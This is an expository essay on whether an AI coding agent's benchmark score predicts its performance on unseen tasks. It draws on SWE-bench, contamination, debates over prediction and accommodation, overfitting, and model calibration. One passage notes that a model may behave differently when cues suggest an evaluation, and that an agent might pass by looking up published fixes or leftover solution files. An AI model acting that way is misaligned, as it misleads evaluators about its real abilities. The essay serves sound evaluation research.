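# Whether agreement with past cases validates evaluations of AI systems on unseen tasks

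## The inference from known cases to new ones

A coding agent is an AI system that, given a bug report, finds and changes the faulty code on its own. Suppose an agent attempts 500 bugs whose correct fixes are already known, and it repairs 400 of them. An engineering manager concludes that it will repair about 80% of the bugs in her own company's code, which she has not yet seen it work on. Her evidence is the agent's agreement with known cases, which are tasks whose correct answers are available for comparison. She extends that evidence to tasks whose answers nobody has yet.

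The 500 bugs are modeled on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule for comparing AI systems. Its tasks come from an older, larger set that Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) describe in *SWE-bench*. They collected about 90,000 pull requests (code changes proposed to a project) from 12 open-source Python projects on GitHub, a site for storing and discussing code. They selected the accepted changes that resolved a reported issue and also changed the project's tests. Then they ran those tests before and after each change and kept only the changes that made at least one failing test pass, which left 2,294 tasks. According to OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), 93 software developers later screened 1,699 of these for vague descriptions and unfair tests, and OpenAI selected 500 of those that passed.

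One of the bugs is in SymPy, a Python library for algebra. A user reported that the function kernS crashed on the input (2*x)/(x-1). The agent gets that report and the whole code base from before the human fix, but not the tests. The evaluator then runs two groups of tests on the agent's work. Tests in the first group failed before the human fix and passed after it. For this bug, one of them checks that kernS returns the right expression for the reported input. Tests in the second group passed both before and after the fix, and they check whether the agent has broken anything else. A task counts as resolved only if every test passes. The score is the percentage of tasks resolved, so resolving 400 out of 500 gives a score of 80%.

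### The argument written out

As the manager states it, her argument has one premise and a conclusion that goes well beyond it. With the missing premises supplied it runs like this:

1. The agent's changes passed the tests on 400 of 500 known cases.
2. The scoring was correct: a pass means a working repair, and a fail means there was none.
3. The known cases did not shape the agent, or the manager has allowed for whatever influence they had.
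4. The company's bugs resemble the 500 in the respects that matter to the agent's success.
5. The agent behaves the same when nobody is testing it.

Therefore the agent will repair about 80% of the company's bugs.

The manager has observed only the test result, and everything else is an assumption until someone finds evidence for it. In *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025) write this kind of inference as M(F) ∧ A → I, where M(F) is the measurement taken on a set of models F, A is the additional assumptions, and I is the conclusion someone wants to draw. They take the scheme from psychological testing, where it takes a good deal of supporting argument to infer a person's general cognitive ability from their score on a set of sequence puzzles. On this view, validity belongs to the interpretation of a score and not to the test itself, so a score of 80% can support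 a modest claim without supporting an ambitious one. They also borrow the measurement theorist Michael Kane's comparison of the steps in such an argument to the spans of a bridge, since one failed step can be enough to defeat the inference even if the others are sound.

The conclusion gives a rate but doesn't identify which bugs the agent will repair. This matters more at the company than on the benchmark, where hidden tests identify the 100 failures. If the agent proposes a change for every bug at the company, roughly one change in five will be bad and will look much like the rest until someone checks it. The word "about" also has to allow for sampling error, because a sample of 500 bugs gives only an approximate rate even if every premise is true.

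A test can reject a correct repair or accept a faulty one. One task in the original SWE-bench came from a complaint that scikit-learn, a Python library for machine learning, ignored a setting called "copy". The test required a warning with the exact wording that the maintainers had settled on in a discussion the agent could not see, so a sensible repair would fail. Conversely, if the only test for a bug repeated the example in the user's report, an agent could pass with code that returned the right answer for that input and left the fault in place for every other.

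### Training, development and test data

Whether the known cases shaped the agent depends on how its developers and evaluators used them. Developers fit a system's parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it, to training data. Jimenez and colleagues, for instance, trained a bug-repairing model on 19,000 pairs of issues and fixes from 37 projects that do not appear in the benchmark. Developers use development data to make choices that training leaves open. For example, a team might try twenty wordings of an agent's instructions on 50 bugs and keep the wording that does best. Test data serve only to measure the finished system, for example on another 100 bugs that the team has not used before.

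The European Union's AI Act, as reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, defines the same three uses but calls development data "validation data". This term can be confusing because in computational modelling, validation means measuring how well a model represents the real system, while verification means checking that the program solves its equations correctly.

Outside evaluators can tune a system too. An evaluator who wants to see an agent at its best will adjust the instructions, the settings and the number of attempts, and each adjustment based on a score lets the scored cases influence the result. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of governments, recommends in its guide for such evaluators, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), splitting the tasks into three non-overlapping sets. A handful (say,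 two to five) are for free experiment. As a rule of thumb, the guide suggests using 70 to 80% for tuning and leaving 20 to 30% untouched until the final run. With 500 bugs, the split could be 5, 370 and 125, and the evaluator would give the manager the score on the 125.

A held-out test uses cases that nobody used to build or tune the system. Freiesleben and Zezulka trace the practice to DARPA, the research agency of the US military, which in the late 1980s needed a way to tell whether the AI research it funded was making progress. DARPA had researchers use public data to build systems for a shared, concrete problem, then measured performance on data withheld from them. A present-day example is the AITE programme of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). According to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*, the programme does not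 expose its test data to models in advance.

Contamination is the presence of test cases, or their equivalents, in a system's training data. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) compares it to showing students the problems and solutions of an exam before they sit it. The report and fix for a public bug both sit on a website from which developers gather training text, so the answer can end up in the training data unintentionally. Whether a bug is held out therefore depends on when a particular system was trained, and evaluators can't tell from the bug alone. The same bug can be held out for an agent whose training ended before the fix appeared and contaminated for next year's agent. One way to account for this is to score an agent only on bugs reported after its training data were collected, and Jimenez and colleagues designed their collection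 procedure so that evaluators could keep adding such bugs.

### Same kind, different kind, real use

A new case is of the same kind as the known ones if the procedure that produced them could equally well have produced it. For the manager's agent, that would be another resolved issue from one of the 12 Python projects, filtered and scored as before. Even predicting the agent's performance on such cases requires inference. NIST's *New Report*, an announcement of guidance on the statistics of AI evaluation, defines "benchmark accuracy" as performance on the fixed questions and "generalized accuracy" as performance across the wider universe of similar questions. The agent's 80% is its counted benchmark accuracy and only an estimate of its generalized accuracy.

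The mixture of cases matters as well as their kind. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) treats each task as having a probability of success for one particular agent and grader, and a population of tasks as a set of such probabilities weighted by how often each task comes up. SWE-bench Verified is convenient for seeing what the weights do. Its annotators judged that 196 of the 500 bugs would take a developer under 15 minutes and that 45 would take more than an hour, which leaves 259 in between. Imagine that the agent repairs 190 of the short ones, 200 of the middling ones and 10 of the long ones. That makes 400, or 80%. Now imagine a company where 10% of the bugs are short, 40% middling and 50% long. If the agent's success rate within each group stays exactly the same, its overall rate at the company is

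0.10 × 0.97 + 0.40 × 0.77 + 0.50 × 0.22 ≈ 0.52.

The benchmark includes every type of bug this company has, and the agent is no worse at any of them here, yet its success rate is 52% rather than the manager's 80%.

A case of a different kind is one the original procedure could not have produced. The company may write its software in another language, or its bugs may appear only when two machines exchange messages in a particular order. People often extend a result to such cases without noticing. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) gives the example of a language model that does well on a mathematics benchmark and is credited with a general ability to reason mathematically. Freiesleben and Zezulka divide this inference into two steps. Extrapolation goes from one benchmark to other relevant benchmarks, and it requires performance to stay stable when the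 problems, the data and the scoring rule change. Conceptualization goes from benchmarks to the task as people ordinarily understand it, here "repairing software". It requires an argument that the benchmark's problems capture the essentials of that task, that its cases cover the range, and that its scoring reflects how well the task is done. More data cannot settle all of this, because the argument depends partly on what "repairing software" means.

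Cases in real use arise under different conditions from test cases, even when they are of the same kind. In software, the bug report may be one irritated line from a customer, an engineer may rewrite the agent's change before accepting it, and the outcome that matters may be whether the customer stops complaining. *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions* (2026) divides the unstated assumptions about medical uses of language models into two groups, which also apply to software. Task assumptions concern whether the test represents the conditions of use, such as how complete the bug reports are. Outcome assumptions concern whether the scoring criterion tracks the result people care about, such as whether customers tend to be satisfied when the code passes its tests.

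*When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) explains why combining separate studies of these links requires additional premises, using an example from legal work. One study finds that AI systems with higher benchmark scores produce fewer defective drafts. Another finds that review by lawyers removes a certain proportion of the defects. To predict the quality of the finished documents from these two results, one has to assume that both apply to the same population of documents and that, for drafts of equal quality, review works equally well whichever system wrote them. Neither study establishes either assumption. If one system's mistakes are harder to spot than another's, lawyers may catch fewer of them even when both systems make the same number.

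The premise about behaviour also matters in real use. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science notes that a model's behaviour may shift when something in its input suggests an evaluation, and such cues are unlikely to appear in ordinary work. Test and use can also differ for a more mundane reason. An agent with internet access might look up the published fix for a known bug, or find a solution file that someone left in the test environment. Its change would pass every test and repair the bug, but by a method that would not be available at the company. This could count as a problem of behaviour or of resemblance, and the manager has to ask about it in either case.

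### Agreement as a check on the evaluation method

People use agreement with known cases to support trust in methods of evaluation as well as in an AI system's answers. Suppose the agent has to write an explanation of each bug, which no automatic test can mark. The evaluator uses a judge model, a language model that grades the output of other systems. She first tries it on 200 explanations that human engineers have already graded, and it gives the same grade on 180. She then accepts its grades on thousands of explanations that no engineer will read. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends this kind of check, against human judgements on a representative sample. Similarly, auditors with a procedure for finding hidden faults in AI systems can try it on systems in which a colleague has planted a fault. If it succeeds there, they may trust it on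 systems that may have faults nobody knows about.

Inferring that the judge will grade new explanations accurately requires the same kinds of premises. The engineers' grades must be right, the evaluator must not have tuned the judge's instructions on the same 200 explanations (or must allow for having done so), the new explanations must resemble the old ones, and the judge must grade in routine use as it did during the check. The conclusion, however, is about the judge. Its agreement with the engineers on 180 of 200 grades is no evidence that the agent is good, since an accurate judge may give most of the agent's explanations low grades. Nor is a high score for the agent evidence that the judge is accurate.

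Still, trust in the system's score depends on trust in the method that produced it. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) makes this point about reports such as "Agent X achieves 82%", whose strength as evidence depends on how valid the grading is. A fixed rule, such as a set of software tests, always gives the same verdict on the same output, but it may not capture what people meant by success. The same uncertainty applies to the manager's 80%. SWE-bench's collection procedure checked each bug's tests against two known cases, the unrepaired code and the human fix. At least one test had to fail on the unrepaired code and pass on the human fix. The agent's repair is new code that nobody had seen when the tests were written.

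## Whether evidence counts for less when it was used to build the theory

The manager's third premise was that the 500 known bugs had not shaped the agent, or that she had allowed for their influence. Philosophers of science have argued about the same kind of premise for scientific theories since the nineteenth century. A theory accommodates evidence if its author built it to fit that evidence. It predicts evidence if it fits that evidence without having been built to do so. Predictivism is the view that evidence supports a theory more strongly when the theory predicted it than when the theory accommodated it.

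Douglas and Magnus, in *State of the field*, use three imaginary scientists to illustrate the intuition that evidence counts for less when it was used to build the theory. The first predicts a result, runs the experiment and is right. The second gets the result first and changes her theory to fit it. The third does the same in secret, then publicly "predicts" the result and repeats the experiment. Most people would call her a cheat. Yet if evidence that a theory was changed to fit is worth as much as evidence it predicted, she has lied about nothing that bears on whether her theory is true.

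William Whewell, a Victorian philosopher of science, held that a theory which correctly predicts a surprising result cannot have done so by chance and must therefore be true. John Stuart Mill thought such successes would impress "the ignorant vulgar" but found it strange that scientists gave them any weight.

### When scientists learned a fact, and whether they used it

Early predictivists judged evidence by whether it was found before or after the theory was proposed. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) recounts, Karl Popper counted a confirmation only if it came from a risky prediction, one that people would have expected to fail had they not known the theory. His example was Einstein's general theory of relativity, which predicted that starlight passing close to the sun would bend by 1.75 arcseconds (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree).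 Astronomers first measured the bending during an eclipse in 1919, four years after Einstein completed the theory. Popper did not think this made the theory more probable, because he thought no evidence could do that for any theory. Imre Lakatos, who developed Popper's approach around 1970, likewise judged a series of theories by whether each new version predicted some fact that nobody yet knew.

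The same theory shows what is wrong with this criterion. The point of Mercury's elliptical orbit closest to the sun, the perihelion, shifts slowly from one orbit to the next. Nineteenth-century astronomers knew that it shifts faster than Newton's theory predicts, by about 43 arcseconds a century. General relativity accounts for the difference. By the temporal criterion, this success is an accommodation, because specialists knew the figure before Einstein started. But if nobody had looked closely at Mercury until 1920, the theory, the orbit and the agreement between them would have been the same, so it is hard to see why the strength of the support should differ.

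Elie Zahar proposed in 1973 that a fact is novel if it was not part of the problem the theorist set out to solve. His Mercury example, however, relied on a different idea, that Einstein had not used the planet's orbit to construct his theory. Michael Gardner later separated the two ideas and named the second use-novelty. If a physicist sets out to explain Mercury's orbit and derives it from principles she adopted for other reasons, the orbit is use-novel even though it was part of her problem. Dellsén (2025), in *An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation over Prediction*, calls this way of drawing the distinction clearly preferable to the temporal one, and most recent work adopts it.

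Discounting evidence that was used to build a theory requires finding out what the theorist used. Scholars still dispute this even for Einstein's general relativity and the orbit of Mercury. Jarrett Leplin also objected on principle that a theorist's hopes, knowledge and intentions do not seem relevant to how good the theory is, and several other philosophers have agreed.

John Worrall, who developed the use-based criterion alongside Zahar, answered by looking at the structure of the theory. The core idea of many theories leaves some numbers unspecified, and he calls these free parameters. The wave theory of light, for instance, does not specify the wavelength of the yellow light from a sodium lamp. A physicist can shine this light through two slits, measure the spacing of the bright and dark bands, and calculate the wavelength from that, a step modellers call calibration. The bands are then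 good evidence for that wavelength, provided she already has reason to believe the wave theory. They do not support the wave theory itself, because a different spacing would have given her a different wavelength. If she then uses the wavelength to predict the pattern from a single slit, and the prediction is correct, the result supports both the wavelength and the wave theory.

Worrall applies the same test to facts known for centuries. Seen from Earth, Mars sometimes appears to move backwards for a while. If Earth and Mars both orbit the sun, as Copernicus claimed, this has to happen whenever Earth overtakes Mars. Ptolemy put Earth at the centre, so he had to add a smaller circle to the planet's path and adjust it until the backward motion matched the observations. On Worrall's account, the backward motion therefore supports Copernicus's core idea, but it supports Ptolemy's system only for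 someone who already accepts that Earth is at the centre.

Schindler, in *Predictivism and avoidance of ad hoc-ness*, points out that Worrall uses two criteria. One concerns what the theorist did in building the theory. The other concerns whether the theory contains a free parameter that the evidence could fix, which doesn't depend on how the theory was built. A theorist might consult the evidence constantly and still produce a theory with no free parameters.

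### Whether used evidence gives any support

Some philosophers have held that a theory gets no support from the evidence its author built it to fit. Ronald Giere argued in 1984 that such facts had no chance of refuting the theory, so their agreement with it does not support it. Colin Howson replied with the example of an urn containing black and white tickets in unknown proportions. Someone draws a large number of tickets, putting each one back, and proposes that the proportion of black tickets in the urn is close to the proportion in her sample. She built this hypothesis entirely from the data, yet the data support it very well by ordinary statistical standards.

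The manager's 80% is a hypothesis of this kind. She read it off the 500 results, and guessing it beforehand would have been pointless. If the bugs were like tickets drawn from an urn, with 400 black in 500 draws, her estimate would be good to within about 3.5 percentage points. But if the developers tuned the agent on those 500 bugs, its success rate on them may be higher than on other bugs from the same source, and the comparison with the urn no longer holds.

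Deborah Mayo's account explains why Howson's example works. On her account, a hypothesis passes a severe test if it would probably have failed had it been false. Suppose a teacher averages her students' scores on the SAT, an American university admissions test, and states the result as a hypothesis about the class average. The teacher was bound to find a hypothesis that fitted, whatever the scores were, but the one she found could not have fitted those scores if it were false, so it has passed the most severe test possible. Mayo says Giere confuses the probability of finding some hypothesis that fits with the probability that a particular hypothesis would fit if it were false.

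Other ways of building a hypothesis from data do make the test worthless. Mayo's example is a study that compared many infant experiences, such as weaning and toilet training, with later traits such as nail-biting. If a researcher makes 100 comparisons where no real connection exists, and each has a 5% chance of showing a "significant" one by accident, she should expect about five false connections. If she then picks those out as her hypotheses, the data will agree with all of them, but she would have found hypotheses that agreed with the data even if infant experiences had no effect on later traits. Hitchcock and Sober object that Mayo defines severity differently here than in the SAT case. Mayo accepts that there are two versions but says they express a single conception.

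### Prediction as a sign of something else

Most predictivists now hold a weak form of the view, that prediction matters only as a sign of some other feature that makes a theory more credible. Strong predictivists think prediction has value of its own, even when two theories are otherwise equal.

Discussions of this question usually start with an example Patrick Maher gave in 1988. One person watches 99 coin tosses, which look random, and then predicts that the hundredth will be heads. Another person writes down all 100 results in advance, including heads for the last toss, and gets the first 99 right. Most people would trust the second person's prediction for the last toss far more. According to Maher, this is because she probably has a reliable method, since the chance of guessing 99 tosses correctly is about 1 in 6 × 10²⁹. The first person knows those results only because he saw them,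 which is no evidence that he can predict the next one.

Marc Lange altered the example so that the 99 tosses alternate strictly between tails and heads. The two people are now about equally credible, since anybody can see the pattern and continue it. Lange concludes that the original difference was never due to prediction as such. A random-looking list made after the tosses is probably just 99 separate facts, and if so, the first 99 are no guide to the hundredth. If someone produced the list beforehand and it was right, something must connect the tosses.

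Peter Lipton argues that accommodated evidence counts for less because accommodation gives a scientist a motive to fudge. She knows the answer she has to get, and she may force the theory to produce it at the expense of everything else that made the theory good. Eighteenth-century chemists thought that burning substances gave off a material called phlogiston. When some substances turned out to gain weight as they burned, defenders of the theory proposed that phlogiston had negative weight. That gave the right answer, but nothing else they knew of had negative weight. A scientist who makes a prediction has no such motive, because she doesn't yet know the right answer. Other scientists can inspect a theory for fudging, but Lipton argues that scientists are imperfect judges of this, particularly in their own work, so it is useful to know whether a theory accommodated its evidence.

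Hitchcock and Sober (2004), in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, argue that building a theory to fit known data is risky because measurements contain random errors. Even a true theory will not match the measurements exactly. If a theory matches them more closely than a true one would, its author has overfitted it by fitting the errors as well as the pattern. New data will contain different errors, so the theory will predict badly. Hitchcock and Sober imagine Penny Predictor, who builds a theory on part of a data set and accurately predicts the rest, and Annie Accommodator, who has all the data before she starts. If we know nothing else about the two theories, Penny's success is some evidence that she didn't overfit, whereas Annie's agreement with the data is not evidence that she avoided it.

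### The overfitting argument in numbers

Statisticians have ways of checking for overfitting that don't depend on who predicted what. Hitchcock and Sober use one that the statistician Hirotugu Akaike published in 1973. In its usual form it is

AIC = 2k − 2 ln L,

where k is the number of adjustable parameters in the model and L is the probability that the model gives to the data once those parameters have their best-fitting values. A lower score is better. Take a model with 3 parameters and ln L = −20, and another with 9 parameters and ln L = −16:

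- 3 parameters: 2 × 3 − 2 × (−20) = 6 + 40 = 46
- 9 parameters: 2 × 9 − 2 × (−16) = 18 + 32 = 50

The larger model fits better, making the data e⁴ (about 55) times as probable. But it has a worse score, so by Akaike's criterion we should expect it to predict new data less well.

The term in k corrects for using the same data both to fit the parameters and to measure the fit. When a modeller fits a parameter, she adjusts it partly to the real pattern and partly to the errors in her sample. On average, under the criterion's assumptions, each fitted parameter makes ln L about half a unit higher on the old data than the ideal value would, and about half a unit lower on new data. The gap is therefore about one unit per parameter, or k in total, and subtracting k from ln L and multiplying by −2 gives the formula. The 6 extra parameters would have to raise ln L by more than 6 to be worth including,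 and they raised it by only 4.

This calculation assumes that the new data come from the same source as the old, under the same conditions. It also assumes many observations for each parameter, roughly normal errors in the fitted values, and models that are reasonably close to the truth. Even then the score is only an estimate, and a difference of 4 could be due to chance. Dowe, Gardner and Oppy argue in *Bayes not Bust! Why Simplicity is no Problem for Bayesians* that the criterion is inadequate for many statistical problems, and they prefer a different measure of simplicity.

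Hitchcock and Sober suggest that accommodation is a defective method only when the scientist fails to guard against overfitting. If we can calculate scores for Penny's theory and Annie's, we should compare the scores, and it no longer matters who predicted what. This seems right for simple cases. In one of their examples, a woman measures her desk, reads 150 centimetres off the tape and concludes that the desk is between 149 and 151 centimetres wide. She accommodated the measurement, which is no reason to doubt her conclusion.

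The guard against overfitting has to work, though, and Douglas and Magnus give reasons to doubt that a formula can ensure this. The criterion cannot be used to check its own assumptions, and it depends on a correct count of parameters. Suppose someone takes the fitted values of 6 of the 9-parameter model's parameters and writes them into the equation as constants. The model now appears to have 3 parameters but fits as well as before, so its score is 6 + 32 = 38, which beats the small model's 46. Its predictions are exactly what they were when it scored 50. To count correctly, one has to know which numbers were taken from the data, which is again the question of whether the evidence was used to build the theory. So the objection that accommodation is harmless when overfitting is under control is correct, but one may need to know the model's history to tell whether it is under control.

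Counting parameters is even less help with modern machine learning, where a system can have more parameters than training cases. *What is overfitting* (2021) quotes the computer scientist Mikhail Belkin as observing that fitting noisy training data exactly does not necessarily lead to poor performance on new data. A perfect fit to the training data therefore does not prove that such a system will do well or badly on new cases, so someone has to test it on cases it was not fitted to.

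### The case against an advantage for prediction

John Maynard Keynes thought that the special value of prediction was "altogether imaginary". He argued that someone who proposes a hypothesis before seeing the data usually has some other reason to believe it, while someone who makes up a hypothesis to fit the data may have none. The predicted hypothesis is then better supported because of that other reason, not because of when it was proposed.

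Howson puts this in terms of probability. Suppose two theories each start with a probability of 0.2. The first implies the result directly. The second has a free parameter with ten equally likely values, only one of which gives the result. Fixing the parameter at that value produces a specific theory whose starting probability was 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02. Both theories now imply the result, so observing it raises their probabilities by the same factor. The theory that predicted the result remains ten times as probable as the one that accommodated it.

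How we hear about a success can also explain prediction's apparent advantage, or remove it. Eric Barnes considers a version of Maher's example with a large community of people who predict coin tosses. The more of them there are, the more likely it is that one will succeed by luck. If 1,024 people each guess ten tosses, we should expect about one perfect record even if nobody has any ability. If we hear only about that person, her record is almost worthless as evidence of ability, even though she did predict the tosses. An evaluator who picks the best of many agents by their scores on the same bugs faces a similar problem.

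These arguments are effective against strong predictivism but do little against the weak form, because an outsider often can't tell how plausible a theory was to begin with or how many alternatives its author tried. If people who predict successfully tend to have better reasons and to have tried fewer alternatives, it is still useful to know that they predicted the result.

*The Epistemic Value of Novel Predictive Success in Scientific and Criminal Investigations* (2025) describes prediction as insurance against overfitting, fudging and hunting through data for hypotheses. In a 2023 article in *Synthese*, Pekka Syrjänen asked whether a theory is better confirmed by data "not used in its construction", as Rubin quotes him on the blog *Critical Metascience*, and argued that current evidence does not establish that it is. To establish it, one would have to show that accommodation (fitting a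 theory to known data) goes wrong more often or more seriously than prediction does, not just that it can go wrong. That depends on how scientists behave, and Hitchcock and Sober explicitly decline to say how often the situations they describe arise in real science.

Prediction also carries a risk of biased data. Dellsén points out that a scientist who has publicly predicted a result has a motive to make the data come out that way. If the data existed before the hypothesis did, nobody can have faked them to support it. He doesn't take this to refute weak predictivism, since a theory can have one advantage from prediction and lack another. But it means that prediction may be an advantage overall in some cases and not in others, depending on whether a biased theory or biased data is the greater risk.

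### What scientists think

Historical examples have not settled whether scientists give more weight to successful predictions than to explanations of known facts. In 1819 the French Academy awarded a prize to Augustin-Jean Fresnel for his wave theory of light. The theory had a surprising implication, that the shadow of a small disc should have a bright spot in the middle, and an experiment found the spot. Worrall argues that the prize committee was nevertheless more impressed by Fresnel's account of the patterns at the edges of shadows, which physicists had long known about.

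Schindler therefore surveyed 214 natural scientists, 278 social scientists and 86 philosophers of science, whom he recruited through email lists, social media and heads of department. They all had a doctorate or were studying for one. He asked them which kind of evidence better supports a scientific theory and gave them three answers to choose from.

| Answer | Natural scientists | Social scientists | Philosophers |
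|---|---|---|---|
| New phenomena correctly predicted by the theory | 54.7% | 36.4% | 54.7% |
| They count the same | 33.6% | 42.5% | 32.6% |
| Known phenomena explained by the theory | 11.7% | 21.1% | 12.8% |

Across the two groups of scientists, about 44% chose prediction. Schindler suggests that the groups may differ because social scientists undervalue prediction, or because they are realistic about how hard it is to predict anything in their field.

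He also asked about ad hoc hypotheses, which scientists introduce to save a theory from refutation. Only about a quarter of the scientists said no one should ever use them. More than half in each group said they were acceptable in some circumstances, for example when there was no alternative or when they helped develop a new theory.

The survey measured opinions, and the people who answered may have been unusually interested in such questions. More importantly, Schindler asked respondents to choose between new and known phenomena. He did not ask about use-novelty, partly because he doubted that they would understand what it means to use evidence in constructing a theory. Two people who agreed completely about use could therefore have given different answers. Someone who thinks that Mercury's orbit was as good a test of general relativity as the bending of starlight would have had to answer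 that known and new phenomena count the same, while someone else might have chosen new phenomena only because nobody can have used them.

### Known cases in the testing of AI systems

*Do Machine Learning Models Predict?* (2026) applies the distinction between prediction and accommodation to machine-learning models. The distinction fits models better than theories in one respect. Leplin objected that use-novelty makes the value of evidence depend on what was in a theorist's mind. For an agent, whether evidence was used depends on which data it was trained on and which scores its developers consulted, regardless of what the developers knew or intended.

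The age of a known case does not determine how much it counts as evidence. Suppose a company fixed a bug in 2016 and has kept the report and the fix in a private archive ever since. The bug is use-novel for an agent that developers finished this year without access to that archive. But a bug that a customer reported last Tuesday is not use-novel if the developers used it on Wednesday to choose between two versions of the agent.

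Discovery dates are still useful evidence of whether a fact was used to build a theory, as Schindler argues against Worrall. Outsiders can seldom see how a scientist constructed a theory, but they can be sure that she didn't use a fact nobody had yet discovered. Similarly, if the manager tests an agent only on bugs newer than the agent, she knows the developers didn't use them to build it. With older bugs, she would have to rely on the developers' records and honesty.

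The developers may have used a past bug only a little. Training an agent on a bug's published fix is a much more direct use than including the bug in a set of 500 and looking once at the total score, though the effect of many such looks can add up. Cases also keep some value as evidence after the developers have used them. The manager learns little about how the agent will do on her own bugs if it repairs 95% of the ones its developers tuned it on, but she learns a good deal if it repairs only 30%, since tuning should have made those bugs easier for it.

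## Verification, validation and calibration in computational modelling

Engineers often use computer models to predict things nobody has measured yet, such as how a new wing will bend or how far a town's wells will lower the water table. Before relying on these predictions, they check the mathematics and the physics separately. *What is Verification and Validation?*, a guide from ASME and NAFEMS, defines verification as showing that a program accurately represents the underlying mathematical model and its solution. Validation is measuring how accurately the model represents the real world for its intended use. *Testing ecological models* (Rykiel, 1996) defines calibration as estimating and adjusting a model's parameters so that its output agrees better with a set of data.

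These words have caused much confusion. Some hydrologists use "verification" for comparing a model with measurements, which engineers call validation, and at least one ecologist has used it for what Rykiel calls calibration. According to Machine Design, a trade magazine, industries used the terms so inconsistently that engineers wrote a standard just for the vocabulary, ASME's *Verification, Validation, and Uncertainty Quantification Terminology in Computational Modeling and Simulation* (2022).

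### Solving the equations right

A groundwater model might predict how far the water level will fall at one spot after a town starts pumping 10,000 cubic metres a day. Its equation describes the water at every point in the rock. A computer can't calculate infinitely many values, so the program divides the ground into square cells and calculates one value for each. This introduces a small error, which modellers call discretization error. To find out how large it is, the modeller runs the program three times, halving the cell width each time.

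| Width of cells | Calculated fall in water level |
|---|---|
| 400 m | 1.16 m |
| 200 m | 1.04 m |
| 100 m | 1.01 m |

She assumes that the error is proportional to some power p of the cell width h:

result = exact solution + C × hᵖ.

If so, halving the cells divides the error by 2ᵖ, and each change in the result is 2ᵖ times smaller than the one before. The result changed by 0.12 and then by 0.03, so 2ᵖ is 4. As a formula,

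p = ln[(1.16 − 1.04)/(1.04 − 1.01)] / ln 2 = 2.

Modellers call p the observed order of accuracy. When p is 2, each halving removes three quarters of the error. The last halving removed 0.03 metres of error, so about 0.01 metres is left. The exact solution should therefore be about 1.00 metres.

The modeller has fitted three unknowns (the exact solution, C and p) to three numbers, so the perfect fit is no evidence that her assumption about the error is right. A fourth run, with cells 50 metres wide, would test the assumption. If it is right, the program should give about 1.0025.

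Solution verification, which ASME and NAFEMS call calculation verification, estimates the error in a particular calculation. Code verification checks that the program itself works correctly, whatever problem someone later gives it. Software developers are mostly responsible for code verification and users for solution verification, because developers can't know how coarse a grid a user will choose. According to the guide, the lack of grid-refinement studies is often the largest gap in verification in solid mechanics.

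The most popular way to verify code is to compare its output with exact solutions that mathematicians have worked out by hand. These exist mainly for simple problems, so developers also use the method of manufactured solutions, in which they choose an answer first and then construct a problem that it solves. For example, the second derivative of sin x is −sin x, so a program given the equation u″ = −sin x, with the right values at both ends, should return sin x. The problem doesn't have to describe anything in nature. Roache's *Verification of Codes and Calculations* (1998) stresses combining code verification with systematic grid refinement. Because the developer knows the exact answer, she can check that the error shrinks at the rate the method should achieve. If the order of convergence, p, should be 2 but comes out as 1, the program probably contains a mistake.

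Now suppose the town starts pumping and the water falls by only 0.60 metres. The verification was still correct, because 1.00 metres is the solution to the equation. But the equation leaves out a nearby river, which replaces the first 4,000 cubic metres the town pumps each day. Making the grid finer will never bring the result below 1.00. The modeller compared the program's results only with each other, not with measurements of how far the water fell.

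An evaluator of AI systems can verify her scoring program in much the same way, by checking that it runs the stated tests and counts the passes correctly. That check would not show the manager whether 80% represents the agent's work at her company. It is also hard to see what verifying the agent itself would involve. Nobody has written equations for bug repair that the agent is supposed to solve, so the evidence has to come from comparing its repairs with cases.

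### Calibration and errors that cancel

Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz (1994), in *Verification, Validation, and Confirmation of Numerical Models in the Earth Sciences*, point out that earth scientists usually know an outcome, such as the water level in wells, much better than its causes, such as how easily water passes through the rock in each place. Modellers therefore adjust their estimates of the causes until the model gives the known outcome.

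The model's predicted fall in water level is inversely proportional to the conductivity of the rock, which is how easily water passes through it. If the modeller raises the conductivity by two thirds, the prediction changes from 1.00 to 0.60 metres and matches the measurement exactly. The model now has two errors, a missing river and a conductivity that is too high, and they cancel at the current rate of pumping. The town then asks what would happen if it pumped twice as much. The river would still replace only 4,000 cubic metres a day.

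| Pumping per day | Real fall | Model before calibration | Model after calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 m³ | 0.60 m | 1.00 m | 0.60 m |
| 20,000 m³ | 1.60 m | 2.00 m | 1.20 m |

Calibration removed an error of 0.40 metres from the case the modeller already knew. In the new case, it turned an overestimate of 0.40 metres into an underestimate of the same size, which is probably worse for a town worried about its wells running dry.

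Agreement after calibration is weak evidence for the model's equation, for the reason Worrall gave about free parameters. If the water had fallen by 0.30 or 0.90 metres, the modeller would have chosen a different conductivity to match. If she had held back a measurement from a summer of heavier pumping, it could have shown that the model was missing a river. A match on that measurement would also have been stronger evidence, because it would have been use-novel. Having many parameters adds a risk of overfitting.

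*Verifying and Validating Simulation Models* (Sargent, 1996) describes two ways to test a model on data not used to build it. Modellers can hold out some of the historical data, or make a forecast and compare it with what the system then does. ASME and NAFEMS add that experimenters should not show modellers their results until the modellers have finished their predictions. Otherwise people tend to tune the model to the results, and the comparison then shows how well the model can mimic an experiment rather than predict one.

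Holding back data for testing does not help if the modeller adjusts the model again after seeing the comparison. Some hydrologists calibrate a model on half their data and test it on the other half. Oreskes and colleagues object that the model usually fits the second half poorly, so the modellers make further adjustments and the second half becomes part of the calibration. They describe such a model as having "forced empirical adequacy", because it fits the observations only after repeated adjustment. They also cite a 1992 review of five studies that checked the predictions of groundwater models years later. None of the models had predicted accurately, sometimes because the modellers had misunderstood the system and sometimes because the system had changed in ways they hadn't anticipated. Five is a small sample, but people had thought these models good enough to use.

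### Whether verification and validation can be separated

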